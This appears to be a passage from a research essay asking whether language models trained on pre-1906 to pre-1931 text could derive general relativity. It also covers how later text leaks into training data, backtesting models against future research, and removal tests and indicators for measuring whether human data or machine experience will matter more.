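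Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that language models would fail this test because they can't invent the premises of a new theory, though they are good at generalising from examples and increasingly good at deriving consequences from premises. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains that before Einstein, Newton's physics fitted the observations extremely well, and astronomers blamed the one known discrepancy, in Mercury's orbit, on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had little reason to rethink space and time. Zahavy accepts that a model could probably derive Einstein's theory if it started from his assumptions.

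That concession makes 1911 an awkward cut-off. Einstein published one of the main assumptions, the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, in 1907, so the model's training data would already include part of the leap. A cut-off of 1906 would test Zahavy's claim better.

The model should also have to make numerical predictions. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out that astronomers had known for decades about the extra 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's precession, whereas general relativity predicted, before it was measured, that starlight would bend by twice the Newtonian amount. A model might find a formula that fits Mercury's orbit by trying enough of them, but it would be much harder to get the starlight figure that way.

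#### Early results

The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, then described to it phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, even though Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a lift (张, 2026, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, relaying a report in Nature).

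A larger model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested whether such models could learn to program from a few examples in the prompt. Given 100 attempts per problem, the models solved some, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, a model given a cipher's encoding function wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

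These failures are weak evidence about what a modern model could do. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 60 times as much text as talkie had. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) report in *A Language Model from 1913* that their own model, TypewriterLM, scored 27.9% on a set of harder school science questions, most of which have four options. That is barely better than guessing, so a model at this level was always unlikely to derive general relativity.

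In an experiment that 张 describes, the economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues used simulated data instead of old books. They gave an AI model planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits but produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each system. The researchers made all the data, so the model couldn't have copied the law from existing text. The result covers only one model, but it suggests that more observations don't automatically lead to a general theory.

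#### Leaked later text

Luo and colleagues asked historical models about 1,744 events from before and after each model's cut-off. In the table, the lower figure in each range includes only answers with the right year and correct further detail. The higher figure also includes answers that got the further detail right but not the year.

| Model | Cut-off | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
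|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, after fine-tuning | 1930 | 34.5–53.3% | 0.0–0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, best fine-tuned version | 1913 | 6.2–20.3% | 0.1–0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6–13.5% | 0.0–0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.2–1.2% | 0.0–0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0–0.5% | 0.0% |

The leaks look small partly because these models recall little of their training data. Stronger models will probably reveal more of any later text in that data, and a single article on relativity could invalidate Hassabis's test.

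Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to journals that the archive had dated by their first issue. Volumes printed decades later had passed the filter, so a model from "1913" had learned about the 1964 Civil Rights Act. Modern introductions and footnotes in old books cause similar problems. *SciTBERT* (2026) adds that the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can also leak. A tokenizer built from modern text may treat a later technical term as a single token, which gives the model a clue that the term matters.

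Fine-tuning can also introduce anachronisms. Levine and colleagues used a 2026 version of Claude to judge talkie's answers, and they acknowledge in *Introducing talkie* that this shapes its behaviour anachronistically. After this training, an earlier version of talkie answered in listicles. Luo and colleagues instead built every answer from words in a pre-1913 source passage, plus a short list of function words.

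Telling a modern model to forget what happened after a certain date doesn't work, although it would be easier. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites 2025 research in which models recalled past economic figures even after researchers told them to observe a historical cutoff. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues turn famous discoveries into puzzles without the usual terminology, which makes recall harder, but a model may still recognise the puzzle.

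#### Predicting next year's research

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by testing a model on discoveries made after its training. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared models' research ideas with papers from January to August 2026. Two models released in 2025 scored 26% on matching the papers' ideas, and four released in 2026 scored 14%, so possible exposure to the papers didn't seem to help. All scored far below the human level. But a model does well on this kind of test by thinking of what people were about to do anyway, so a brilliant idea that nobody pursued would count as a failure.

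Vague ideas can also score well. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) found that later astronomy papers engaged with over 90% of the questions from one GPT-4.1 system but answered only about 15%. The questions scored about 1.1 out of 3 for specificity. The share answered was almost the same before and after the model's training cut-off (14.7% and 16.0%), so memorization probably doesn't explain the result. A fair test would require claims specific enough to be proven wrong.

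### Removal tests

A removal test measures marginal value directly. Suppose a developer freezes a model at the end of 2027 and continues training four copies. One gets the new human data from 2028, another gets new experience data, a third gets both, and the last gets neither and trains on older data instead. All use the same amount of computing. If $S$ is a copy's score on tasks from 2029, the costs of cutting human data and experience data are

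$$\Delta_{\text{human}} = S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{experience}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{experience}} = S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{human}}.$$

If people are still the main source of novelty, $\Delta_{\text{human}}$ should be larger than $\Delta_{\text{experience}}$. If experience is taking over, $\Delta_{\text{experience}}$ should be larger by a margin that grows with each later test.

The copy with neither source shows how far the two can replace each other. Suppose it scores 50, the copies with one source score 60, and the copy with both scores 62. Removing either source then lowers the score by only 2 points, but removing both lowers it by 12.

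An alternative design gives each source the same budget, such as $50 million for experts and $50 million for computing and robots. This is closer to the choice developers face, but the result depends on that year's prices. Expert-written training environments combine both kinds of data, so their cost would have to be split between the two budgets.

The choice of tasks could also decide the result in advance, since questions about elections favour human data and formal proofs favour experience. Researchers should therefore report results separately for news about people, general reasoning and physical skills, and repeat the test with web search switched on. They would also have to control what agents read while collecting experience, because an agent that browses the web for a year picks up a lot of new human text.

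Levine and colleagues come close to a removal test by comparing talkie with a "modern twin", which has the same design and used the same amount of computing but learned from recent web pages. The twin did better on average, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models did similarly well on basic language understanding and numeracy. This fits the view that new human data adds more to a model's knowledge of the world than to its general ability.

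The remaining gap is hard to interpret because talkie's text came from scanned pages full of errors. In a separate experiment, models trained on such scans learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised that to 70%. The talkie comparison also replaced the whole corpus, whereas a removal test would keep the old data and withhold only the new.

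Families of models with successive cut-offs would suit the purpose better. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by then. It also cites a 2021 finding that models perform worse on text written after their training period, and that making them larger doesn't fix this. The finding supports the view that models will keep needing new records, though not necessarily new human reasoning.

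### Tracing outputs to training data

Retraining a large model four times is expensive. Data attribution tries to estimate what would happen without the retraining. For a model that has minimised its average loss $L$ over $n$ examples, removing example $z$ changes the loss on an output $q$ by approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

The gradients $\nabla L$ show how changes to the weights would affect the loss on each example, and $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, describes how sharply that average loss curves. A positive result means the model would do worse on $q$ without $z$.

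The formula assumes that training reached a minimum and that removing the example would barely change the weights. Large language models often haven't reached a minimum, and $H$ is far too big to compute exactly, so developers have to approximate it. The only sure check is to retrain the model without the supposedly important data and see whether the prediction holds, so accurate predictions for a small model don't guarantee accurate ones for a large model.

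Outsiders often can't even tell whether a text was in the training data. *Reading or Remembering?* cites 2024 work in which methods for detecting this barely beat chance on models trained on the Pile, a public text collection. Earlier successes had compared texts from different periods, so the methods may have detected when a text was written rather than whether the model had trained on it.

Even perfect attribution could mislead. If a hundred pages report the same fact, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each page gets almost no credit. If a model learned the fact from a synthetic paraphrase, the paraphrase gets the credit instead of the person who first reported it.

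### Existing forecasts

The available forecasts cover only parts of the question. Villalobos and colleagues projected in 2024 that demand for text would reach the supply in 2028, but their projection doesn't cover which source of novelty will matter most after that. Mercor's revenue forecast for 2030 is about one company's customers.

Hassabis expects a system to pass his test within the next decade, according to El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026). In an interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, he said that systems were still far from being able to invent Go or relativity, but that AGI was probably three to five years away. These are his personal judgements, and his company is trying to build AGI.

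None of these forecasts addresses which source will have the most marginal value. A forecasting site could ask whether, in a removal test on a leading model in 2036, cutting new human data will reduce performance more than cutting new experience data. The question would need to specify the tasks and the budget in advance.

### Indicators to check each year

The thresholds in this table are proposals. "For" means evidence that people remain the main source, and values in between leave the question open.

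| Indicator | Latest value | By 2028 | By 2031 | By 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' spending on human data divided by their spending on computing for experience (2026 = 1) | Nearly $5 billion in annualised sales at four data suppliers; no matching figure for computing | For: 0.8 or more. Against: under 0.5 | For: 0.8 or more. Against: under 0.25 | For: 0.8 or more. Against: under 0.1 |
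| Robots' own attempts as a share of hours used to train leading robot models | 0% for GEN-1's base model (Generalist) | For: under 10%. Against: over 30% | For: under 30%. Against: over 60% | For: under 50%. Against: over 90% |
| Share of important open conjectures solved with a formal proof, in one attempt without hints | 2 of 68, or 3% (Epoch AI) | For: under 10%. Against: over 25% | For: under 15%. Against: over 50% | For: under 25%. Against: over 75% |
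| Replicated laboratory discoveries where the system chose the question and the experiments | The Anthropic and Ginkgo projects don't qualify, because people set the goals | For: none. Against: at least one | For: under three a year. Against: over ten a year, in three or more fields | For: a small minority in every field. Against: most discoveries in three or more fields |
| Agents trained from scratch, compared with equally expensive systems that started from human text | Superhuman in board games (DeepMind); no research results from Ineffable Intelligence in Kahn's September report | For: no win outside games. Against: a win in one practical field | For: no win outside games. Against: wins in three fields | For: wins only in narrow fields. Against: the best general system |

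The spending ratio is set to 1 at the start because outsiders don't know its true value, so developers or auditors would have to report how it changes. A fall to 0.8 could be ordinary fluctuation. A ratio that keeps halving every few years would suggest that developers get more from an extra dollar of computing. But the ratio leaves out corrections that users provide for free.

The robot thresholds are high because a few hundred robots could record as many hours as people do without matching their variety. A small majority of hours by 2036 would therefore be little evidence about marginal value.

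A score of 2 out of 68 on proofs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%, so a 2028 score below 10% might not be an improvement. Each test would need new problems of similar difficulty. Machines should overtake people in mathematics first, so a high score there would be weaker evidence against the forecast than a low score would be for it.

One laboratory discovery by 2028 would show that the process can work without a person choosing the question. Ten a year across several fields would be hard to explain by one unusually easy subject. The threshold for 2036 has to be a comparison with people, because the forecast is about the main source of novelty.

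The last indicator also gives stronger evidence in one direction than the other. A general system trained from scratch that beat all others would almost refute the forecast, but failure to build one would be much weaker evidence for it, because Silver and Sutton's agents can start from human text. If a removal test on a leading model conflicted with any of these indicators, the removal test should count for more, since spending, hours and discoveries measure marginal value only indirectly.
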